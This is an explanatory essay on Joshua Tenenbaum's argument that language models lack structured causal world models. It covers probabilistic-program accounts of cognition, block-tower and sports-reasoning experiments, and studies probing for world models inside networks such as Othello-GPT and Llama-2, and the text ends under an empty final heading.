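# Joshua Tenenbaum on whether large language models have structured world models

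## What Tenenbaum says language models are missing

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), builds computer models of how people learn and reason. He doubts that training ever larger systems to predict text is the best way to give machines the kind of causal world model that people think with. He wants researchers to build the world model first and add language afterwards.

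A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, trained on text. Training begins with next-token prediction, in which the network takes in part of a text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. Developers repeat this across trillions of words and word pieces, then usually train the network further by other methods. A reasoning model is an LLM that has been trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding the network for good results), to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

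A world model is an internal representation of how a situation works, which a person, animal or machine can use to predict, explain and plan. Someone who notices a glass at the edge of a table can imagine it being bumped and falling, and move it. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese feature article, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions. Tenenbaum means a structured world model, one made of separate objects, variables and causal rules. Someone with such a model can change one part and keep the rest. For example, they can imagine that the glass is plastic or the floor is carpeted and still apply the same rules of falling.

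Companies now also sell products called world models. Quartz describes Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, as generating explorable 3D environments from text prompts, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 as creating virtual worlds where AI agents can practise. 蒋 considers Marble essentially a 3D video generator and Genie 3 a video-game simulator, and says a true world model sits inside an agent and lets it foresee the results of an action before acting. Tenenbaum also uses the term for a model inside an agent. DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of people playing the game Minecraft, comes closer to this sense because it tries out actions in its own internal model of the game.

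### Four claims

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, sets out his position at length. He wrote the essay for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, from a keynote talk of August 1, 2025. It contains four claims that are easy to run together:

1. People and animals model the world from the start of life. They do not acquire the ability by learning to predict patterns.
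2. Developers who train a system on prediction can only hope that a world model will appear in it.
3. Systems that come out of such training have uneven abilities, and they generalize weakly and unpredictably to situations unlike their training data. (Researchers call good performance in such situations out-of-distribution generalization.)
4. An architecture for world modelling, which language then extends, is a better route to human-like AI and to an understanding of the mind.

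He is surer of some of these claims than others. He states the claim about people and animals as fact, saying that modelling the world, drawing inferences and choosing actions are "core functions of brains that exist from the start". His example is the mouse, which has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's, no language and no huge body of training data, yet works out how to move and handle objects in places it has never been.

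Tenenbaum is more careful about emergence. He criticizes what he calls the scaling thesis, the view that more data and computing power, applied to simple predictive learning, will produce general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that a large network which learns to predict the next word across many different texts is learning a world model. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself if the training data include enough video and 3D simulation as well as text. Tenenbaum objects that the learning mechanisms are "dumb-by-design" and that their builders "hope" for everything else, from world models to morality. His complaint is that nothing guarantees these things will emerge. He doesn't say that a world model cannot form inside an LLM, so finding one would not contradict him, although it would remove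 much of the reason to worry about relying on hope.

Tenenbaum presents his claim about the better route as a bet. He also calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", and he expects it to keep producing economic gains. But he doubts that it is the *best* route to understanding the brain or building machines with "truly human-like intelligence". Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, said flatly that scaling LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him beside Sutskever, who by then thought that the field had left its "age of scaling" and returned to an age of research. Tenenbaum's position is more modest than LeCun's and much harder to refute by building an impressive system. If a scaled-up LLM matched people, LeCun's prediction would be wrong, but Tenenbaum's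 claim would still hold as long as the machine got its results in some way that people do not.

He also admits that his own approach is far behind the industry's. Its parts exist as small prototypes, and he wants to run larger experiments, which he says would cost a tiny fraction of what is now spent on scaling. At an MIT symposium he pointed to a competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA asked for machines with the common sense of an infant. The MIT entry combined a neural network with a statistical method for inferring an agent's goals from its actions, and succeeded on 98 percent of a series of tasks, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Tenenbaum called such results "very simple first steps".

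### Scaling up and growing up

Tenenbaum often sums up the disagreement as a contrast between "scaling up" and "growing up". He explained the two phrases most fully in a *Community Perspective* interview for AI2050, the Schmidt Sciences programme that funds some of his research.

In scaling up, a developer applies a very simple learning rule to a great deal of data, and something intelligent emerges at the end. Tenenbaum said that emergent phenomena can be fragile, and that nobody quite knows where they come from or when they apply. A child, by contrast, begins with some intelligence and uses it to get more. Babies spend their first year or two without language and still make things, help people and interact with them.

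The two routes also lead to different kinds of generalization. A system that finds patterns in data should do better on a new case the more that case resembles the data. Tenenbaum grants that with enough data this "can be very powerful". A mind with a model can go further from its experience. His example is the early months of COVID-19, when epidemiologists had almost no data on the new disease but could make reasonable guesses because they had models of how epidemics spread and of how infection by air differs from infection by touch.

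Proponents of scaling expect reasoning and planning to emerge from training on text. In children, Tenenbaum says, thinking comes first and makes it possible to learn a language from very little of it. He said large language models train on hundreds of human lifetimes of data, perhaps much more, while a child of three or four can already do a lot with language. His colleague Laura Schulz, who studies how children learn, likened the difference between GPT-4's training data and a child's to the difference between the population of Tokyo and the number of people in one room.

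Tenenbaum does not want to build artificial babies. He told AI2050 that engineers who understand aerodynamics can build planes, rockets and balloons without reproducing big birds.

MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a study from the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe that bears on whether infants start out with models of the world. The study tracked the gaze of 144 babies as they watched animated animals, mostly familiar ones with a new one now and then. The babies looked longer at the new animals, and their looking pattern matched a probabilistic model of rational exploration. This supports early and efficient curiosity better than it supports a built-in model of objects and causes, because a learner whose only aim was to improve its predictions would also have reason to look longer at whatever it had not seen before.

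### Uneven ability

Tenenbaum's claim about generalization is the easiest to test experimentally, and he supports it with two comparisons. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in December 2024. It scored as well as the top one in a thousand American students on the AIME, a very hard national math contest for high schoolers, but could not play a game of tic-tac-toe. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders.

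These comparisons describe two models at two dates, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. Tenenbaum gives no reference for either comparison, and he does not say whether the children's contest used pictures, which a model could misread even if it knew how to do the sums. He showed his MIT audience a visual failure of this kind, using a distorted-text test like those that websites use to keep out bots. People in the room easily read the word "uncertainty", but a generative AI system answered "CAPTCHA", the name of the test, and reported that it was highly certain.

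Researchers call this unevenness "jagged", and Tenenbaum cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for the word. In July 2024, Karpathy gave the example of a leading model that answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

Tenenbaum explains such failures in fluent systems with a distinction from research on language and the brain. Formal linguistic competence is the implicit knowledge of a language's rules that lets a person produce and interpret sentences. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language for tasks that also require other skills, such as logical and causal reasoning, modelling the world and understanding other people. Someone with only formal competence could write directions to the station that are perfectly grammatical but wrong.

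Two bodies of work support the distinction. In the first, Evelina Fedorenko, Roger Levy and their laboratories at MIT found that even GPT-2, a small, early language model, could predict activity in the brain's language regions and the extra time readers take over a sentence with a surprising twist. Tenenbaum concludes that such models capture formal competence but fall far short on functional competence. In the second, which studies people, Fedorenko's group can locate a person's language regions in a brain scanner in about five minutes, and these stay quiet while the person does mathematics, reads computer code or solves a Sudoku. People with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still think logically and plan a strategy.

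This is strong evidence that human thought does not depend on the brain's language system. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because a network need not divide its work as a brain does, and training on text might produce any ability that helps predict text, including reasoning. Tenenbaum's own example suggests that it does, since GPT-5.2 got everything right on the AIME, a test of mathematical reasoning, which counts as functional competence on his definition. The distinction fits GPT-2 well, but later models have some functional competence, so the complaint about them has to be that it is patchy.

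### His statements from 2023 to 2026

Tenenbaum's emphasis has shifted since 2023, and by June 2024 he was offering a constructive programme as well as a criticism. When *Wired* asked him about GPT-4 in 2023, he called it "remarkable but quite different from human intelligence in a number of ways". MIT News highlighted his remark that the model lacked a kind of motivation that is crucial to the human mind. In June 2024 he spoke in Montreal on how to combine neural language models with probabilistic ones, the subject of UQAM's *From Word Models to World Models* (2024). His UCLA lecture that November, *Scaling Intelligence the Human Way* (2024), had the same title as his keynote the following August.

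His most generous wording is in the abstract for another talk, MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Josh Tenenbaum* (September 16, 2025). He credits the leading AI systems with achieving one of the field's oldest dreams, since they can take in any language and respond much as a reasonable person would. But he adds that the processes inside them do not "(at least obviously)" have much in common with the human mind.

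In 2026 he turned to the newer systems that learn from video and simulation. "What we actually have is the ability to run many different models," he told *New Scientist*, in a passage that MIT News reproduces, and he called it a misconception that the brain holds a single world model. 蒋's August 2026 article, which appears to adapt the same interview, reports that he doubts anyone could reproduce the richness of human thought just by making world models bigger. According to the article, human reasoning needs several layers of causal abstraction, the ability to reason from a supposition, and models of other people's minds. His doubt about scale therefore extends beyond models trained on text.

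### The objection from evolution

One objection is that Tenenbaum compares the wrong things when he sets an LLM's training beside a child's few years of learning. If babies and mice can model the world from the start, that is because natural selection, a simple process with no world model or foresight, shaped their nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, pretraining, the long first stage of an LLM's training, does for the network what evolution did for the brain, and childhood should be compared with whatever the network learns afterwards. Karpathy argued along these lines in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He treated pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution that provides a starting point for further learning.

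The objection seriously weakens the argument from data. "Hundreds of lifetimes" sounds like a lot compared with one childhood, but rather little compared with the history of animal life. The objection also shows that an undirected process can produce a world model, so the fact that babies have one early doesn't prove that engineers must build one in by hand.

Jacob Andreas, an MIT computer scientist who spoke at the same symposium as Tenenbaum, has the best reply. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports him saying that whatever evolution did to prepare an infant to learn, "it really has very little to do with language". Evolution shaped living things to handle the general kinds of reasoning and learning problems they have faced throughout their history. An LLM is trained on text, which people produce after they have done that learning. Both processes are long and blind, but they involve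 different problems, so there is no particular reason to expect them to produce the same starting point.

Andreas's point seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than Tenenbaum's. It is about what the training data contain, so it applies less as developers add video, simulated worlds and reinforcement learning on tasks where the system must act, all of which look more like the problems animals face. It also leaves open how good a starting point text alone provides. One way to find out is to put a trained model into a situation its training did not cover and measure how much experience it needs to learn the rules, as the game-based test ARC-AGI-3 does.

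## How Tenenbaum thinks a mind builds a world model

Tenenbaum thinks a learner in an unfamiliar situation should build a world model, which in his theory is a small computer program. Random choices in the program represent what the learner doesn't know, and much of thinking consists of running the program.

Tenenbaum and his collaborators wanted a way to represent human knowledge that could capture two of its features, which Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2014), in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, call productive and graded. Knowledge is productive because people combine a stock of concepts in new ways to describe particular situations. It is graded because people believe things more or less strongly. Computer code is good for representing combinations of concepts, and probability theory is good for representing degrees of belief.

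### Updating beliefs about a canoe race

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. The prior, P(h), is how probable the hypothesis seemed before the evidence came in. P(e | h) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(e) is how probable the evidence is overall. The result, P(h | e), is called the posterior and is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

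A probabilistic program is computer code with random choices in it. Each run makes those choices afresh and produces one possible world. As an illustration, take a much simplified version of the sports problems that Tenenbaum's group uses in experiments. Four canoeists each have strength 1 or 2 with equal chance, the pair with the higher total wins, and a coin flip settles ties. Written roughly as a program, this is:

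```
strength(person) = 1 or 2, with equal chance
total(pair)      = strength(first) + strength(second)
winner           = pair with the higher total; if tied, flip a coin

condition: Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale
query:     is strength(Sam) equal to 2?
```

The first three lines define the possible worlds. There are 16 ways to assign the strengths and two ways for the coin to land, so there are 32 equally likely worlds. The condition discards every world in which Sam and Kay lose, leaving 16. Sam is strong in 11 of these, so the chance that Sam is strong rises from 1/2 to 11/16. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Sam's pair wins 11/16 of the time when Sam is strong and half the time overall, so the chance that Sam is strong given a win is (11/16 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 11/16.

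Now suppose we learn that Kay was half asleep and paddled with strength 1, whatever Kay's real strength. We only have to change how we calculate the total. Sam's pair now wins half the time if Sam is strong and one time in eight if Sam is weak, so the chance that Sam is strong becomes (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/8) = 0.8. Kay's chance of being strong had also risen to 11/16, but it drops back to 1/2 because the win no longer depends on Kay's real strength. Val's chance falls from 5/16 to 1/5, since Val lost to a weaker crew than we thought.

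Here, recomposing the causal model meant adding one fact about one person and keeping every other rule. This gave us new answers to several questions, all consistent with each other. A system that had learned only that winners tend to be strong would need to see many sleepy winners before it got this right.

Programs also solved a practical problem, because earlier Bayesian models of the mind came in incompatible formats. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum point out that nobody can write a grammar as a graphical model (a network of variables joined by their dependencies), or a graphical model as a grammar. They propose programs as a single language for all these models.

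### Judging towers of blocks

The best-known application is to physics. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", something like the software that makes objects fall and collide in a video game. To predict whether a tower of blocks will fall, their model reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments. Because the exact position of each block is uncertain, it runs several slightly different versions. If the tower falls in most of them, the model predicts that it will fall.

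This model fitted people's answers in five experiments and reproduced several of their illusions and biases. It also needs no training on towers labelled stable or unstable. Tenenbaum gives the example of a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks. People can immediately judge whether a bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor, and the same kind of simulation predicts these judgments almost as well as it predicts their judgments of stability.

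Some researchers doubt that people simulate this much. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a neuroscience paper, describes recent experiments in which people seemed to rely on a quick, inflexible mapping from what they saw to what they did. If a simulation model fits people's answers well, then simulation could produce those answers, but a shortcut might produce many of them too.

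Tenenbaum contrasts the physics engine with vision-language models, which are LLMs that also take in images. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023; final version January 2025). They showed the models photographs of real block towers and asked whether each was stable. They also asked how responsible one block was for holding up a pile, and whether a ball would have gone through a gate if another ball had not been there. They measured how well the models' answers fit human answers with R², which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

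| Task | Best AI model | Its fit to people | People's fit to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tower stable? | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 |
| How responsible is this block? | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Would the ball have gone through? | Fuyu | 0.185 | 0.698 |

On the second task, the other four models gave the same rating every time. The models did better when asked how many blocks would fall if one were removed, and GPT-4V and Fuyu came close to human performance on that question.

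These numbers measure how closely the models' judgments match people's, not how well the models understand physics. People judged the towers correctly only 65.6 percent of the time, so a system that got every tower right would also have matched them imperfectly. None of the five models got every tower right, and only GPT-4V was reliably better than chance. Tenenbaum stresses that the models failed even though they could recognize the colours of the blocks. That is true of GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, but the other three had trouble listing the colours from top to bottom. In the larger piles, even the best model's count was off by more than one block on average. Some of the failures may therefore be failures of vision.

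Two follow-up studies tested whether training would help. In the first, *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025), Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, trained two small versions of the model Qwen2-VL on 10,000 labelled images of simulated blocks. Training raised the larger version's accuracy from about chance to between 61 and 91 percent on piles of the sizes it had trained on. Models trained on short towers did somewhat worse on tall ones. Training a model to judge stability did not teach it to predict what would happen if someone removed a block, although a model trained on both tasks could do both.

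The second follow-up tested the idea that a model must act to learn physics, as a child does when playing with blocks. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B for moving blocks to good positions and compared it with a copy that learned from correct examples. Acting made no clear difference. After training on stability judgments, the two versions scored 94 and 97 percent on simulated towers but only about 60 percent on photographs of real ones, below the human average. One version learned to centre a block on top of a tower almost perfectly, but it scored about zero out of 20 when the block started on the floor beside the tower and the task was otherwise the same.

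That last failure is the kind of weak generalization Tenenbaum complains about. A structured model would store the rule "move the block to the middle" separately from the distance involved. But the researchers trained small models on one narrow task at a time, and the largest in the second study had 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Neither follow-up tested a leading commercial model, and GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus are long out of date. The results show that narrow training can produce brittle models, but leave open how a current frontier model would do.

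### From sentences to programs

People can also reason about a scene they have only heard described. Tenenbaum's group explains this with a framework called rational meaning construction. *From Word Models to World Models*, a 2023 paper by Lionel Wong, Gabriel Grand and colleagues, sets it out in full. An LLM serves as the "meaning function", translating each sentence into a piece of a probabilistic program. An "inference function" then uses the program, rather than the LLM, to work out what follows.

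Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds*, tried this on the bumped table, using words instead of pictures. Their system works as follows:

1. A program written by the researchers generates random tabletops. It creates up to eight stacks of blocks and picks a colour, height and position for each.
2. Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, translates the description into conditions. "There are no red blocks on the right edge" becomes an instruction to pick out the stacks that are red, on the right and on an edge, and to require that there are zero of them.
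3. The program keeps only tabletops that meet the conditions.
4. A physics engine hits each table with a fast-moving object and counts the blocks on the floor.

The system simulated ten tabletops for each answer, in line with an earlier estimate that people run 5 to 13 simulations in their heads. The researchers wrote 64 descriptions and recruited 160 people, who rated on a seven-point scale whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall. For comparison, they had Codex answer the questions directly, once with only the instructions and once with ten examples of human answers.

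The full system's average answers matched people's with an R² of 0.76. Codex alone scored 0.40 without examples and 0.34 with them. On the easiest descriptions, Codex without examples did quite well, scoring 0.73 to the full system's 0.91. On the hardest, which combined three or four ideas such as number, position and height, the full system scored 0.69, while Codex fell to 0.16 without examples and 0.06 with them.

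The system did worst where people reasoned differently from it. When told that half the blocks are yellow and half are red, people give an exact answer, while the system gets a noisy one from its samples. People also assume that a speaker who mentions the edge of the table has a reason to, so they give extra weight to the blocks there, whereas the system takes the sentence literally.

The comparison was uneven, though, because Codex alone had to answer without working anything out first, while the full system had a physics engine and a hand-written model of tables and blocks, which would be expected to help. Codex's accuracy as a translator is more interesting. In the ten cases where the full system's answers differed most from people's, the researchers found only one translation error.

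### Building the model on the spot

Rational meaning construction does not explain where the program comes from. The model synthesis architecture (MSA) is a hypothesis about its origin, first proposed by Tyler Brooke-Wilson in his doctoral dissertation at MIT. According to this hypothesis, the mind builds a small, temporary model for each problem from pieces held in memory, including only what seems relevant, rather than keeping one giant model of everything.

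The reason is that a mind doesn't have time to answer every question in light of everything it knows, as an ideal reasoner would, and nearly all of that knowledge would make no difference to the answer. If it first picks out the few facts that matter, it can reason about them properly, though it may pick the wrong ones.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a prototype from the LLM Llama 3.1 70B and the probabilistic programming language WebPPL. Given a story about a sports tournament, the LLM first turns the results and the questions into code, in which a term like "effort level" has no definition yet. The LLM then describes in English which variables matter and how they depend on one another, suggesting for instance that stronger athletes tend to try harder. It produces eight drafts of this description,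 scores them and keeps the best. Finally it writes a program that defines every term, and WebPPL computes the answers. The main change from the block experiment is that the LLM now proposes the variables and the causal links, as well as translating the sentences.

The researchers tested the prototype on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, with eight questions per story about athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy, and future matches. In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that spelled out how the causes worked. In the second, 80 people read vaguer versions and had to infer what was left out. For the third experiment, 20 people invented new facts in the style of a sports commentator, such as an energy drink, a pulled muscle or a bad night's sleep. Another 20 people then judged nine stories with those facts added.

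The prototype's answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. The same Llama model on its own matched people less well overall, whether it answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first. The gap was largest in the third experiment, which used invented facts, and very small in biathlon. On its own, Llama tended to overreact to upsets. If a strong athlete lost once to a weak one, it often reversed its estimates of how strong both were, while people and the prototype gave more weight to the rest of the record.

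This comparison is fairer than the one with Codex, because the same LLM supplies the background knowledge in every version, and in one of them it also reasons in words. It suggests that turning the knowledge into a program made the answers more humanlike. But the third experiment was small, and Wong and colleagues did not include a reasoning model. They expect such a model to do better on its own and also to write better programs inside the architecture, and they do not know which improvement would be larger.

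### How much the language model supplies

Tenenbaum himself raises the most obvious weakness, which is that scientists wrote at least part of the code in every area where these models predict people well, while no outside programmer writes the code in anyone's head. The prototype reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its prompts contained complete worked examples from other sports, and it rearranged the parts of those examples much better than it invented new ones. It couldn't handle a remark like "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it an example program that put events in order. The domains, a table of blocks and three sports, also cover only a small part of what people can think about.

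For scientists, at least, having to write models by hand is becoming less of an obstacle. Tenenbaum expects coding tools to cut the time needed to program a Bayesian model from weeks to a day or less. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to explain people's wrong answers to ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples. The LLM makes small edits to a correct program for the puzzle, and the method keeps an edited version only if it reproduces the person's exact mistake. The method accounted for 49 percent of the human errors they studied, far too many to model by hand.

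That result is awkward for Tenenbaum in one way, because the method also captured about half of reasoning models' errors. If short programs describe machine mistakes as well as human ones, then finding a program that fits human answers is not evidence of something only humans do. LeGris and colleagues also caution that their programs describe the rule a person finally applied, not how the person found it.

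A deeper problem is that the MSA prototype gets its causal knowledge from an LLM. Llama supplied the facts that tired athletes paddle badly and that injuries carry over to later matches, and it learned them largely by predicting text. So LLMs seem to contain much of what a world model needs, which is roughly what defenders of scaling have long said.

Tenenbaum distinguishes having knowledge from having a model. He compares an LLM's weights to long-term memory in the brain, which neuroscientists think stores most knowledge in a spread-out, implicit form. To reason coherently, a mind still has to assemble the relevant pieces into an explicit model in which each belief constrains the others. In the canoe race, for example, someone may know that sleepy people paddle badly and still forget to lower their opinion of Val.

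The sports experiments give this answer some support, because Llama had the knowledge in every version and used it in a more human way once it was in a program. But the answer is also a large concession, because it means that training on text can supply the parts and that the dispute is about how a system puts them together. A reasoning model might do that in the text it writes before answering, or by writing and running its own program. A network might also do it internally, and researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

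## Whether world models form inside language models

Ilya Sutskever argues that an LLM trained on enough varied text learns a world model, meaning a model of the people and things behind the words, because good prediction requires it. People write about things that happen, so what they write depends on how the world works. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, quotes him calling text "a projection of the world". For example, a network might have to predict the next word in "Ana put the key in the drawer, then moved it to her coat. On her way out she took the key from her..." The answer is "coat", even though people often keep keys in drawers and the word "drawer" has just appeared. A network that tracks where the key is will predict better here than one that only tracks which words go together.

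In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this argument for simple worlds, such as board games, that have a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They show that if a network identifies exactly which next steps are possible in every state, it allows exactly the sequences that the world itself allows.

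Real networks' predictions are only nearly right, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. A high prediction score therefore doesn't show whether a network has a world model.

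### Reading and editing a board

Researchers look for a world model inside a language model with two techniques, probing and intervention. Both use activations, the numbers the language model computes as it processes its input. In probing, researchers train a second, much smaller model to read some fact off the activations. If this probe works on new cases, the activations contain the fact, but the language model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers intervene by changing the activations until the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the language model's output changes to match.

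In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. Each game was a series of random legal moves, written as a list of squares. The network received no rules and no picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

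They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes do work if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white.

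For the intervention, Li and colleagues took 2,000 positions and edited one square in each, for instance turning a white disc on E6 black. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged about 2.6 errors without the edit. With it, they averaged 0.12 errors for boards that could arise in a real game, and only 0.06 even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is a small version of what Tenenbaum wants from a structured model, because changing one part had the right consequences while the rest stayed the same.

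Mitchell called the result a proof of principle, but pointed out that a humanlike model of Othello would also contain the rules, support reasoning about strategy and adapt to new versions of the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including the open-weight LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. Because they trained the models on Othello moves, this is evidence about what such networks can learn, but only weak evidence about what they learn from ordinary text.

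### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Meta's Llama-2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. They entered the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained simple probes to read latitude and longitude from the models' activations. For places not used to train the probes, the largest model's R² was 0.911. For places in New York City, many of them obscure, it was only 0.359. Another probe recovered the year in which historical figures died, with an R² of 0.835.

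A probe could get such results from a network that has no map and stores only which country each place is in, because the probe itself could learn where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training. The probe still put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others. Its average error more than doubled but stayed well below chance. They consider this weak evidence that the network itself had learned the geography. They also fixed the value of one neuron in the smallest model, which changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, a film and a book.

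They describe these representations as basic ingredients of a world model but say that the representations are not themselves a causal model. A map of France, for example, shows where Paris and Lyon are, but not what will happen to traffic if the railway between them closes.

### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question from behaviour. They prove that any agent which is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it. The theorem assumes that:

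- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities of what each action leads to never change;
- the agent sees the whole state and makes no random choices;
- for goals with up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

The proof recovers the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways, either by getting the door open on more than six of ten pushes or by getting it open on six or fewer, and it must commit to one. Because the robot does nearly as well as possible, its choice shows which outcome is likelier. Changing the number six narrows down the probability. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and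 P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an outcome has a true probability of one half and the agent is optimal, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and within 0.05 when it can handle 201. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything.

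The theorem supports the case for emergence, but it doesn't cover LLM pretraining. A network that only predicts text doesn't pursue goals over many steps, and Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. The theorem fits agents trained by reinforcement learning better, provided they are already general, which Tenenbaum doubts. It also shows only that an agent's choices contain enough information to recover a world model. The agent may not use that information to plan, and the recovered model is a table of probabilities, which need not show which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

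### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

The best-known evidence against the emergence of world models comes from two studies led by Keyon Vafa. In the first, his team trained networks on taxi directions for Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each example contained a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The team trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks.

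At first, both networks almost always produced valid routes, and 97 percent of the shortest-route network's answers were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. When they replaced 1 percent of turns at random, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The share was 8 percent when they replaced 10 percent of turns, and zero when they replaced half. The random-walk network held up far better. Its routes were valid 97 percent of the time with half the turns replaced, and 74 percent of the time with three quarters replaced.

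But even the random-walk network seemed to lack a coherent map. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, any continuation open to one is open to the other. On a test of whether the networks followed this rule, where 1 is perfect, the random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also tested full-scale LLMs on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on a similar test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

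The second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network can go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to finding the laws behind them, as Newton did. The researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out distance.

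A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so a network that sees only positions has little chance of working out the mass. The test is harsh in that respect, which might explain errors about mass but doesn't explain formulas that leave out distance.

The same study found that after further training to reconstruct the board in Othello, a network often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict the next move.

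Mitchell has suggested that networks like these may hold many local rules and no coherent model, according to The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*. The article cites a rule that researchers found in Othello-GPT, which treats square B4 as empty if no one has played there before a move on A4. That is often true in the training games but not always in Othello. Quanta Magazine calls such collections "bags of heuristics". They explain why a system can excel at familiar problems and fail after a small change, the unevenness Tenenbaum complains about.

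### A second look at the taxi network

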